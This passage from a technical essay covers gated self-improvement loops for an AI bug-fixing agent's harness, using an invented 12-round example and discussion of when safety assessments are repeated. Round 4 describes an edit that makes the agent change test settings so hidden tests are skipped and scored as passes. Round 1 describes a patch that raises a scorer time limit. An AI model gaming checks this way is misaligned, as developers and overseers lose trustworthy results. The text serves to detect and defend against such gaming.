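  send the hash of this record to someone outside the team          J

TEST ONCE
  run the original and frozen harnesses on the test set             E

REPORT
  gain, interval, number of candidates, search cost, running cost   J
```

The gate rejects a patch that would change a locked file, as it would any other bad proposal, and the search continues. But if a locked file has actually changed, the permissions failed and earlier results may be wrong too, so the loop stops.

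The check for names comes from *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes scoring programs for agent tasks and improves its own harness. The check rejects edits that name a task or a benchmark. HarnessCompass put a similar rule in its editing model's instructions, but neither system's results show how much a mechanical check adds. The check would miss a shortcut that avoids names, such as the special answer option in LiveMath.

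Suppose an edit does no good but changes the result on 40 of the 200 tasks in each set. It would raise the search score 44% of the time and gain at least four points in validation 13% of the time, so it would pass both rules about 6% of the time. Over 12 rounds of such edits, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. A stricter rule would accept fewer useless edits but also reject more real improvements. Even with the four-point threshold, an edit that is truly four points better fails validation about half the time. The final test is meant to catch the useless edits that pass both rules.

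The loop always edits the current harness because a single line of versions is easy to audit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results, which come mostly from single runs, suggest that keeping an archive of versions can lead to better ones. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) includes pseudocode for an archive design in which each step either tests an existing agent on another task or creates a new agent. The editor can compare how agents from different lineages handled the same task. Developers who want an archive can change how the loop chooses what to edit and leave the sandbox and the final test as they are.

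### A run with 600 tasks

All the numbers in this run are invented. The original harness solves 84 of the 200 search tasks (42.0%) and 82 of the 200 validation tasks (41.0%), at $0.40 per attempt.

In round 1, the editor finds that many attempts end in timeouts. Its patch adds a faster way to run tests but also raises a time limit in the scorer's settings. The editor couldn't write to that settings file, but the patch lists the change. The gate rejects the patch before any task runs. The editor may resubmit the faster way to run tests without the change to the time limit.

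**Round 2.** The next candidate prompts the model for three fixes and has it pick one. The search score rises from 84 to 92, but each attempt now costs $0.84, 2.1 times as much, so the gate rejects the candidate without running the validation tasks. The extra fixes may be worth the money, but the developers can test that separately by giving the original harness the same budget.

**Round 3.** This edit shows the agent the first failing test in full and shortens the rest of the output. The search score rises to 101 (50.5%), and the validation score rises to 96 (48.0%), a gain of seven points. The cost is 1.1 times the original. The gate accepts the candidate and returns only that decision to the editor.

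**Round 4.** The search score jumps to 148 and the validation score to 136, which is 20 points above the current harness. The gate holds the candidate for a reviewer, who reads the patch and some of the search transcripts. The reviewer doesn't read the validation transcripts, so that their contents can't influence later edits. The new instructions tell the agent to change a project's test settings if the tests are slow. This causes some hidden tests to be skipped, and the scorer counts skipped tests as passes.

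The reviewer rejects the candidate, and the developers change the scorer so that a skipped test counts as a failure. They add this case to the initial checks and rescore the saved output of both the original and the current harness. The original now gets 81 validation tasks right and the current harness gets 94. The gain is still 6.5 points, so the edit from round 3 stays. No agent has to run again, because only the scoring has changed.

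**Rounds 5 to 12.** The next eight candidates are all rejected. Two fail the checks, three don't raise the search score, and three gain less than four points in validation. This many rejections would not be unusual, since the loop in *Veritas* kept four edits in 32 rounds and the main AIDE² run accepted seven of 99.

The search has cost $1,504, and the developers stop at their planned limit of 12 rounds. Before freezing the candidate, they estimate what the test could detect. With four attempts per task by each version, the standard error would be about 2.4 points. The test would then detect a true gain of seven points about 83% of the time and a gain of five points about 55% of the time. They would prefer more tasks but decide to go ahead, and they write the record:

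```
candidate    round 3, harness hash 9f2c...e1
baseline     original harness, hash 41ab...07
model        exact dated version, temperature 0.6, high reasoning effort
container    hash c07d...5a, history removed, network rules version 2
scorer       version 2, hash be18...93
memory       hash 77d0...4c, restored before every attempt
limits       50 turns, 110,000 tokens and 30 minutes per attempt
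test         200 named tasks, 4 attempts by each version, same week
failures     crashes and timeouts count; a server fault reruns both versions
analysis     average difference per task, sign-flip test, two-sided p < 0.05
```

The system runs the test after a colleague outside the team has received the hash of this record. The original harness succeeds in 325 of 800 attempts (40.6%) and the frozen one in 365 (45.6%). The gain is 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.7 and a p-value of about 0.04. The developers adopt the new harness under the rule they fixed in advance.

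They report that they accepted one of 12 candidates, that the search cost $1,504 and the test $672, and that each attempt now costs 10% more. They quote the test gain of 5.0 points rather than the validation gain of 6.5 because the validation results helped decide what to keep. The interval is wide enough that the improvement could be large or barely worth the extra cost.

### When to test again

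The result applies to the frozen harness with one model, one set of tools and one evaluator. If any of these changes, some of the evidence no longer applies:

| What changed | What to run again | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Original and current harness on the validation set, then a new final test | Evidence |
| A tool, package or other part of the harness | The startup checks and the whole validation set | Evidence |
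| Scoring program only | Known good and bad fixes, then the saved output of both versions | Evidence |
| Tasks, container or network rules | Both versions on all affected tasks | Evidence |
| Permissions or safety rules | Any archived version, before it is used again | Judgement |
| Speed of the servers | The current harness, in the same period as new candidates | Judgement |

A change of base model can reverse the ranking of two harnesses. Shah and Kathrotia's unrestricted rewrite did slightly better than their harness with gated edits on the model used for the search, but on the stronger model the rewrite's score fell to 30.0%, while the gated harness scored 37.5%. With 40 tasks, either difference could be due to chance. But the rewrite's drop is enough reason not to assume that a harness will keep its score when the model improves.

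It is risky to test a changed tool only on the tasks the change seems likely to affect, because the editing model in Agentic Harness Engineering predicted few of the failures its edits caused.

To publish a new performance figure or choose between versions again, the developers also need new test tasks, because the old results have already influenced their choice of harness. A steady source of new bugs helps, like the monthly releases that provided the test tasks for VERSE.

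Organizations that assess AI systems for dangerous abilities face the same question. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that the wrong event triggers these assessments. AI companies' safety frameworks, their published rules for testing powerful models, do call for tests with good harnesses. But a new assessment mostly follows a training event, such as the end of a training run or a large increase in computing power. A harness that rewrites itself between assessments doesn't trigger a new one, because the model is unchanged.

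They argue that if the quality of the work has a maximum and the agent can reach only a fixed set of changes, the gains from further revision must shrink toward zero. But an agent may be able to enlarge that set by writing itself a tool. For example, a script that isolates tests could let it check fixes it couldn't check before. The system would still have some ceiling because its model is frozen, but it could improve well beyond the level at which it was last assessed.

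This argument assumes that harness changes extend what a model can reach. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test this but have not run it. The same model would work first without tools, then with the ability to run tests, then with code search as well, and finally with the ability to write tools and keep them. At each level, the researchers would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the count stayed the same, these harnesses would not extend the model's reach, and assessing the model alone would miss nothing.

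*Elicitation or Expansion?* gives a partial answer. It found mostly greater reliability, but one edit made new questions solvable. Greater reliability alone could still matter to an assessor.

Reassessing after every edit would be impractical, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion produces false alarms because a harness can expand without much effect. For the bug-fixing agent, a workable rule would be to repeat any safety assessment before deploying a newly accepted harness that has a new tool, wider access or a clearly higher score. Small accepted edits can add up, so each new harness should be compared with the last assessed version rather than the immediately preceding one. This rule is an engineering judgement, and the gate's records contain the information needed to apply it.
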